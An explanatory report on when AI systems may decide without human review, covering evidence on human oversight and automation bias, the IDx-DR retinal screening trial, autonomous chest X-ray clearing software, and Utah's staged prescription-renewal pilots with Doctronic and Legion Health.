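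The main reply, from economists and computer scientists, is that many policy problems really are prediction problems. Kleinberg and colleagues (2015) compare them to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires a forecast but no theory of how umbrellas affect rain. Their leading example is hip and knee replacement. Some patients die within a year of surgery, too soon to benefit much from it. They estimate that reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier ones would avert 10,512 futile surgeries, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

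Wang and colleagues answer that this wrongly delays nearly four patients for every futile operation it prevents, and that a patient's risk of death does not show how much that patient stands to gain. They concede that their objection would be weaker if the system reassigned only the riskiest 1% of operations, so the dispute becomes largely about which cases the software should handle. Even then, if the same prediction calls for different actions in different people, the deployer has to show that the system makes good decisions as well as accurate predictions.

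### Whether a human reviewer solves the problem

A popular alternative is to allow almost any system as long as a person reviews each decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found this approach around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

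Green argues that hardly any of these policies rest on evidence that people can do the job. Decades of research describe automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It causes errors of omission, when people fail to act because no alert sounded, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice despite contrary evidence. Police officers in London who checked live face-recognition alerts judged three times as many matches correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. However, staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their screening tool's errors.

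*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

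That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study in the pool used the same design for several tasks, and its accuracy figures show this contrast.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
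| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A human reviewer adds four errors per hundred cases in the hotel review task, and must also be paid, but removes 17 per hundred in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the system is wrong. If so, review works least well where the system outperforms its reviewers, which is also where deployers most want automation.

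Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though that analysis was exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the same pattern appeared in almost entirely different studies.

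Both meta-analyses measure average performance, which would not reveal whether a reviewer stops rare catastrophic errors. A reviewer who does might be worth having even if they slightly lower average accuracy. A deployer also has to know which is better to apply the comparison with "the better of the two", and they can learn that only by testing both on the task.

Sometimes a person should not intervene at all. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle of climb, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

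This evidence also weakens the premise that decisions made without a human reviewer lack an important safeguard. If reviewers catch few errors, removing them loses little. Deployers therefore cannot rely on review to make up for an unsuitable system, and the case for showing fitness first also applies to many reviewed decisions. Green proposes a similar requirement for government agencies, which would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. They could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

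### The cost of withholding a useful system

Demanding proof takes time, during which existing procedures keep making mistakes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They divided each algorithm's benefits by its net cost to the government. The ratio was infinite in all four fields, meaning that the algorithm more than paid for itself. Two of the three researchers also worked on the study of misplaced trust in language models, so the two findings are evidently compatible. All three conclude that governments should put much more effort into developing and carefully evaluating algorithms, but not that governments should roll them out.

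*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) estimates the cost of delaying the use of algorithms in one case, Danish college admissions. In a simulation in which colleges reject the lowest-ranked 10% of students, ranking by even the weakest of the algorithms would raise government revenue by $86 million a year for each cohort. Forgoing that revenue is a real cost of keeping the current system, but the figure excludes the losses to wrongly rejected students.

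A small calculation shows when the objection should win. Suppose that an office decides 1,000 cases a month and its staff get 30 wrong. A new system would get 10 wrong if it suits the work and 60 if it does not, and a month's silent trial, in which it runs on live cases without affecting anyone, would reveal which. Waiting for the trial costs 20 avoidable errors if the system is suitable. Launching at once costs 30 extra errors if it is not. If q is the probability that the system is suitable, waiting is better when

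20q < 30(1 − q),

or when q is below 60%. An office with good grounds for putting q at 90% should expect to lose 18 cases by waiting and 3 by launching, so insisting on the trial would do more harm than good.

Supporters of limiting autonomous decisions have to concede some points. An AI system's errors should be compared with those of the process it would replace, not with perfection, just as a driverless taxi should be compared with human drivers. Deployers should need less proof as the stakes fall and as evidence from closely similar settings accumulates. The people a delayed system would have helped did not choose to wait, so anyone who blocks a system after its deployer has produced good evidence should have to justify that decision too.

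The office has to estimate q from results on similar cases rather than from its own confidence, since the participants who judged language models rated wrong answers as more likely right than not. The calculation also counts every error equally, so the office needs a higher q before it launches the system if the system's mistakes are harder to reverse than those of the staff or fall mainly on one group of people.

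## Reading eye scans and chest X-rays without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first diagnostic AI that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image. The program, now called LumineticsCore, shows how a maker and a regulator can limit a system's task to what the evidence supports.

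Diabetic retinopathy, the condition IDx-DR looks for, causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose some of their sight, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR moves the test to the primary care clinic, where staff usually cannot read a retinal image. If a specialist had to check every result, the clinic could not give patients an answer immediately.

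### One question, one population, one camera

IDx-DR detects only whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. A patient meets this definition if at least one eye reaches a set level on a standard severity scale or has swelling at the centre of the retina. Guidelines recommend yearly checks below that level and a specialist's evaluation above it.

An operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks the photographs' focus, exposure and field of view within seconds, so the operator can retake a bad one or use drops to widen the pupil. A second algorithm looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into one result for the patient. The result is "detected", "not detected" or a notice that the images are not good enough.

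The FDA's indications for use state what a device is for and which patients it suits. For the IDx-DR device, they cover adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and they allow only images from the Topcon NW400 camera, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the agency's decision summary. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist, and those with no result need an immediate retest or the same referral. The maker also had to specify in advance which software changes would require a new submission to the FDA.

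The maker later adapted the program to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. Because of the camera restriction, it funded a new study to test the program with this camera at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study.

A program that screens for one disease can also miss signs of others. In the original trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. The label includes a warning that the program does not screen for glaucoma, but a patient who hears "not detected" may still think their eyes are healthy.

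### The 900-person trial

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators were clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a cross-sectional scan of each retina, so the reference standard drew on more information than the program had. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the program's output.

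Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Before the trial, the researchers and the FDA agreed on targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx-DR reached 87.2% and 90.7%, after a correction for the extra patients with high blood sugar whom the trial recruited. In raw counts, it flagged 173 of 198 people with the condition and cleared 556 of 621 without it. It produced a result for 96.1% of the participants who had a reference grading.

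The specificity result is well above its target, but the sensitivity result is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. Another 40 participants had no reference grading, and if the program was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%. Ten of the 33 people whose images the program could not read had the condition, so it is important to refer people who get no result.

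Most of the 25 patients IDx-DR missed had milder disease. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed disease that threatened their vision. But with only 16 proliferative cases, a program that missed 17% of such patients on average would still have a 5% chance of catching them all.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test, where the experts graded the same photographs that the program analysed. A buyer who relied on that figure would have expected 3 misses per 100 affected patients instead of 13. However, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, judged against the same severity scale, had lower average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. At least one of the paper's authors was affiliated with the program's maker, so readers may want other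 comparisons as well.

### What a positive or negative result is worth

A doctor sees the test result without knowing whether the disease is present. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

positive predictive value = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

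negative predictive value = (1 − b) × c / [(1 − b) × c + b × (1 − s)].

The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients at three base rates. The middle row uses the rate among the 500 trial participants whom the researchers recruited without targeting people with high blood sugar. Of those 500, 97 had the condition.

| Base rate | Correct referrals | Needless referrals | Missed cases | Positives that are correct | Negatives that are correct |
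| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 13 | 51% | 98.5% |
| 19.4% | 169 | 75 | 25 | 69% | 96.7% |
| 25% | 218 | 70 | 32 | 76% | 95.5% |

At a 10% base rate, almost half of the positive results are wrong. A positive result leads to an appointment with a specialist, who examines the eye before treating anything. That error rate would be unacceptable if patients went straight to treatment. The FDA also reasoned that everyone with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination, so a false positive sends patients to a visit they were already due for. The needless visits still take up specialists' time and worry patients, and the agency mentions the risk of alarm fatigue. But the screening sends only 171 of the 1,000 patients in the table to a specialist.

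The FDA's case for tolerating false negatives is weaker. The agency argued that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later tests offer further chances to find it, and that patients should see an eye specialist for other conditions anyway. But when operators tested 24 people with IDx-DR ten times each, 23 got the same result every time, so repeating the test on an unchanged eye would probably repeat the mistake. A later test would catch a missed case mainly because the disease had become more visible. Fewer than half of patients keep to the schedule of specialist visits.

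Poor attendance is also the best argument for the program. Suppose 100 patients have the condition, half of them see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologist catches 73% of those, or about 37 people. Testing all 100 with IDx-DR in primary care would find 87, although the gain would be smaller if some patients skipped the test or the follow-up visit.

In the ACCESS randomised trial, an autonomous AI system raised completion of eye screening among young people with diabetes to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the program, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and accepts liability for it by contract.

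Accuracy in those clinics is harder to establish because patients with a negative result rarely have the full reference examination. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% for a later version, almost the same as for the original. But those figures come from a comparison of software versions for the regulator, not from everyday use.

### Clearing only the X-rays that look normal

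A chest X-ray can show dozens of different problems, so software that answers a single narrow question would not be much use. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, instead limits what its ChestLink software can decide. ChestLink checks adult chest X-rays for 75 findings, according to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a product page from Sectra, which now owns Oxipit. If ChestLink classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it signs the report and no radiologist reads the image. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals also automates only one part of a doctor's job.

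With this design, a false positive does little harm, because a radiologist reads the X-ray as before. The dangerous error is clearing an abnormal X-ray. The hospital can therefore choose a very cautious threshold and accept that the software will clear fewer X-rays.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Without seeing the software's output, two chest radiologists decided which images were normal, and a third settled disagreements. The Radiological Society of North America summarises the study in *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, and a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, lists the counts.

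| | Sent to a radiologist | Cleared by ChestLink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal X-rays | 1,090 | 10 |
| Normal X-rays | 309 | 120 |

ChestLink correctly cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, which was 7.8% of all the X-rays, and flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones. Yet 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, or 1 in 13. That share is so high because 72% of the X-rays in the study were abnormal. The software would do better where most patients are healthy, and among outpatients it could clear 11.6% of X-rays.

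In their reports, the hospitals' own radiologists identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. Only one of ChestLink's ten misses was critical, a case of pneumonia in a 44-year-old man. The radiologist had also reported that X-ray as normal, and a CT scan five hours later showed the infection.

### Fewer misses, but worse ones on average

Counting misses does not show how much harm they do, so Plesner and colleagues (2024) compared the severity of errors by AI and by radiologists on X-rays from 1,961 patients. They used another commercial tool, which they adapted for a purpose outside its label. A chest radiologist graded each missed finding as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant, without knowing whether the software or a radiologist had missed it.

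When set to a sensitivity of at least 98%, the tool correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the normal X-rays. It made fewer critical misses than the radiology reports did, but its average miss was more severe, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. Both can be true. Suppose radiologists miss 100 findings, 10 of them critical, and the tool misses 20, 5 of them critical. The tool makes half as many critical misses, but a quarter of its misses are critical, compared with a tenth of theirs.

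Plesner suggests that radiologists consider the patient's situation when interpreting an image, while the software does not. A radiologist may leave out an old scar because it is unrelated to why the patient came in. Plesner concludes that software that signs normal reports must be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the same standard of care.

The choice of threshold also matters. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The software missed it at the 98% setting but caught it at 99% and 99.9%. The study's totals imply that the 99.9% setting would clear about 179 normal X-rays and miss about one abnormal one, while the 98% setting would clear about 385 and miss about 25. The 98% setting therefore adds roughly one miss for every nine extra normal X-rays it clears.

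Automatic clearing would not necessarily reduce critical misses, even if the software has a lower rate of them than radiologists do. The software clears only X-rays it has classified as normal, so a radiologist who also read them could only find more problems. Any improvement has to come from the other X-rays, if radiologists use the time saved to read them sooner or more carefully, or if the software's markings help. Neither Danish study tested this, because both applied the software to old X-rays.

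### A year of running without consequences

A silent trial, in which nobody acts on the software's output, shows how well the software performs with a hospital's own equipment and patients. Silent trials also suit other hospital software, such as sepsis alarms. For *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a 12-month silent trial of Annalise CXR Enterprise, a competitor of ChestLink, at five hospital sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

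The software analysed 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422 of them, or 20%, as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%. The researchers compared its output with radiologists' reports, which a language-processing program had sorted into normal and abnormal. By that comparison, about 6% of the X-rays the software classified as normal, or roughly 750, were abnormal. Experts reviewed these disagreements and attributed 412 to labelling errors by the language program. They found 31 clinically significant misses, most involving lesions that were subtle or overlapped other structures.

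Storey and colleagues report significant misses in 0.05% of all X-rays (31 of 63,083). For a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared, the relevant rate is 31 of the 12,422 cleared X-rays, which is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 British radiology reports, which found 15 significant misses and 9,821 correct clearances, or about 1 miss in every 650 clearances.

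Both figures may be too low, because they include a miss only if the radiologist's report mentioned the problem. A tumour that both the radiologist and the software overlooked would count as an agreement. The Danish reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, which suggests that this could happen often, although many of the findings they left out were probably unimportant.

### What changes when nobody reads the image

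A silent trial cannot show what happens once people act on the output. A doctor who receives a normal report may stop looking for the cause of a patient's symptoms. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The paper also points out that radiologists would be left with a harder mix of cases, which could tire them, and that they might become less sure of what a normal X-ray looks like. There is no standard definition of "normal", so two products that clear the same share of X-rays may be clearing different kinds of X-rays.

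Automation also removes the usual way of finding errors. Hospitals audit radiology by comparing one reading with another, and X-rays cleared by the software would have no human reading to compare. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. At the miss rate in the silent trial, a 10% sample from all five sites would turn up about three significant misses a year. If the miss rate doubled, the sample would turn up about six, but six or more would also appear by chance in roughly one year in eleven even if the miss rate had not changed. A 10% sample would therefore be slow to show that the software had got worse.

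Vasilev and colleagues found only 11 studies of automatic sorting of chest X-rays for many conditions, and only two were prospective. The share of X-rays that the software sorted ranged from 15% to 99.8%, largely because some studies covered hospital patients and others mostly healthy people. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low, yet conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. They work for Moscow's health department, and the study they rely on most is their own. In that study, the software sorted 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays, with clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05%. They also report that it produced no false positives, which is hard to believe of software that holds back doubtful cases.

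### Where software may sign a report alone

The European Union has gone furthest in certifying these products. ChestLink has a certificate that lets its maker sell it there for autonomous reporting. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that the Berlin company Vara obtained one in September 2026 for software that clears mammograms in breast screening programmes. Screening suits this approach because about 97% of the mammograms are normal, according to a company figure cited in The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Vara sets the threshold separately for each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance.

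A certificate does not entitle a hospital to stop having doctors read the images. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could report 15–20% of them as normal, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. But a physician still validates the results there because Dutch law and the EU's AI Act require it, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. In Britain, Nash and colleagues write, radiation rules require a human to sign every report, so autonomous reporting is illegal even though an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

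In the United States, IDx-DR can still give its result without a doctor reading the eye scan. In 2026, the FDA granted breakthrough status to a chest X-ray tool from the company Aidoc. This status speeds up a product's review but does not authorise its sale. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes the tool's output as preliminary report text.

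## Prescription renewals in Utah, with autonomy granted in stages

IDx-DR went through a clinical trial before the FDA let it work alone. Utah has taken a more gradual approach with Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions. Physicians first check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then every renewal after it has gone out, and finally only a sample. This is a staged release, in which people review less of the system's work as measured results meet set conditions. Doctronic's agreement with the state describes the stages in detail, but not the results the company must achieve to move from one to the next.

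The service addresses a problem with renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that once a prescription runs out of refills, only a licensed prescriber can renew it, and pharmacists generally do not qualify. Patients who email their doctor for a renewal are asking the doctor to do unpaid work. Many prescriptions for chronic conditions also change little over time.

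The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All parties had signed it by 24 October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For 12 months the state will not enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic, as long as the company follows its safety plan. Patients keep the right to sue if the system harms them. The service opened in January 2026.

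### What Doctronic may renew

Doctronic may renew about 190 common medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The list includes vitamins, antihistamines, antidepressants, heart drugs and blood thinners. The system may not start a treatment, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, injections or short courses of antibiotics.

A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph, then checks Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it still works, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software recommends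 a renewal.

The system must refer the case to a physician if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. It must also refer cases that are too complex, although the agreement does not define the threshold. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and the prescription the pharmacist receives is labeled as the work of an AI.

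To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, which found that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The 99.2% figure is weak evidence about renewals, because urgent care starts from a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is a change that the patient has not noticed or does not think to mention.

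### Three phases and two sets of conditions

In March or April 2026, a second company, Legion Health, received permission to renew prescriptions for psychiatric medicines in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summarises the terms of Legion's permission and compares them with Doctronic's.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicines | About 190, for many conditions | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants |
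| Phase one: a physician reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% |
| Phase two: a physician reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% |
| Phase three: physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Legion's system may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These triggers are more specific than Doctronic's, partly because Legion's list of drugs is much shorter.

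Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a review, but it sets no passing thresholds. A physician reading the agreement therefore cannot tell whether the AI would pass if physicians agreed with it 91% of the time. The state can still refuse to let the company proceed, but it would be choosing the standard after seeing the results.

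The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in phase two, and an April 2026 letter from the state also describes clinician review soon after each prescription goes out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in that phase. The agreement is the more authoritative source, although the state can amend it in writing. If 1% of 1,000 renewals were wrong, full review would cover about ten bad renewals and a 10% sample about one.

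Autonomous decisions begin in phase two, because the pharmacy can then fill a prescription before a physician reviews it. A prompt review still limits the harm, since a physician who spots a mistake the next day can call the patient, but the agreement sets no deadline for that review. A week's delay could matter if the mistake involved a blood thinner, though it would hardly matter for an unnecessary antihistamine.

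Sampling in phase three has a different weakness, because 5% of a small number of renewals is too few to catch errors reliably. If the service handles 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample is ten cases. If 1% of renewals are wrong, the chance that those ten include an error is about 10%. The state could ask for a minimum number of reviews instead of a percentage, and for review of every renewal of the few drugs that can do serious harm quickly.

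### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. The first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

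Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one was meant to cover 250 patients, so the results may well come from fewer than 250 requests, although one patient can make several. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% figure would run from about 86% to 95%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

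The 97% figure is also generous because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to, so they could overturn objections but not add any. Suppose second physicians had reviewed every renewal and had also objected to 9%. Both physicians objected to 3%, so each would have objected alone to 6%.

| Both physicians approve | Only one objects | Both object |
| --- | --- | --- |
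| 85% | 12% | 3% |

Counting the cases that at least one physician approved gives 97%, while counting only those to which no physician objected would give 85%. The first reviewers' 91% is the fairer single figure. In this example, the two physicians agree in 88% of cases, close to the first reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, likewise reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

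Physicians judged 69% of Doctronic's referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the state's data sheet, reports that patients whom the AI did not clear got a telehealth appointment with a human. About 9 of every 100 requests went to a physician needlessly. Physicians would have held up another 2 to 6 that the AI marked for renewal, depending on whether one objection is enough or both reviewers have to object.

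Erring toward caution is better for a new system, and the state welcomed it. But Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. This would change the system's reliability, because it would renew some prescriptions it used to refer, and the physicians' reviews of its earlier recommendations do not cover those renewals. The agreement describes regular updates as a benefit and does not require Doctronic to repeat any phase after an update. A sensible rule would require physicians to review renewals before they are issued after any change that raises the approval rate, at least for the kinds of cases the change affects.

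### How much a 98% threshold can establish

Legion's conditions are much better than having none, but the first of them is easy to pass by luck. To get above 98% on 250 requests, a company can have at most four disagreements, since five would give exactly 98%. Four give 98.4%. If d is the true rate of disagreement and the requests are independent, the chance of passing is

the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of C(250, k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(250 − k),

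where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 250. The second condition allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Less than 1% |
| 4% | 3% | Practically none |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% does not meet the first standard but would still pass almost half the time. A true rate as high as 4% is just compatible with four disagreements in 250. The second condition is much stricter and would stop nearly all systems with either rate, but by then patients are receiving the medicines before anyone checks. At a 4% rate, a full phase two would include about 40 disputed decisions. The tenth would make failure certain and would come after about 250 requests on average, so the state could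 avoid most of the rest by ending the phase at that point.

Doctronic's results, 91% on one measure and 97% on the other, would both fail Legion's first test, which requires 98% agreement. The comparison is a little unfair, because Doctronic covers many more conditions and its reviewers may have been stricter. The threshold is also a problem, because if two careful physicians agree only 88% of the time, a good system should not reach 98% agreement with either of them. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a system reached 98% because its cases are simple, because reviewers object only to clear mistakes, or because reviewers have stopped reading closely.

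### Why agreement with physicians is not the same as safety

The physicians in the pilot judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose 2 in 100 patients have developed kidney disease that makes their medicine dangerous, and do not mention it. The AI recommends renewal for all 100, and the physician, reading the same answers, approves them all. Agreement is 100%, but two patients are in danger. If instead all 100 are fine and the physician asks for an unnecessary blood test in nine cases, agreement falls to 91% although the AI made no mistakes.

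Unlike the expert readers in the IDx-DR trial, Utah's reviewers do not routinely see more information than the program did. A memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information that a full health record could contain but a pharmacy database does not, including recent laboratory values, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and discharge notes showing that a hospital stopped the drug. The office acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term treatment, which is the work Doctronic does.

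The state nevertheless decided against making health records compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both. One argument, which is fair, was that a strict requirement would exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. A second was that the list of medicines already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. This is harder to accept, because Doctronic may renew all the drugs in the memo's own examples of useful record entries: kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder for people on common antidepressants.

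Averages also hide rare dangers. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners on the list can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' histories have often changed after six months. If 10 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and reviewers object to none of those renewals, the true objection rate for that group could still be as high as about one in four. Even if reviewers object to none of the 250 renewals, the true rate for all patients could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

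The count of disagreements also gives a missing allergy check the same weight as a missed internal bleed. Doctronic does rate the severity of disagreements, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, every case reported after about three months fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. This is somewhat reassuring, but physicians were checking every renewal at the time, and a patient who is harmed may not connect the harm with a renewal or know where to report it. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the state judged harm to typical users unlikely.

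The state could collect better evidence in three ways. Physicians could decide each case from the full record before seeing the AI's recommendation, which would also make them less likely to defer to it. Testers could pose as patients with a problem they mention only if the chatbot asks the right question, such as a bleeding ulcer, and count how often the chatbot finds it. The state could also follow up with patients after 30 or 90 days and compare their hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

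### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had heard of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner may need to adjust the dose, look for new interactions or notice that a drug has stopped working. They warned that patients who renew without an assessment could spend years on outdated treatment.

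The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out. They said practising specialists had examined the plan before launch, and they invited the board to review the data and future proposals. They also objected that the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting.

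This answers the charge that patients were in danger in April, but not the objection to removing the physician later, which is the purpose of the pilot. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates do not by themselves establish safety, and that the renewals physicians had questioned were a reason to keep physicians involved. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that the system is safe and works equally well for different groups of patients. That evidence should cover missed problems, medication errors and wrongly denied renewals.

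The state's strongest argument is its comparison with ordinary practice. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, according to the May memo, and telehealth companies renew medicines for people whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Many patients do not get the careful reassessment that the physicians' groups describe. By the memo's own account, though, a pharmacist often knows the customer and an emergency doctor examines the patient, so these comparisons are not a complete defence.

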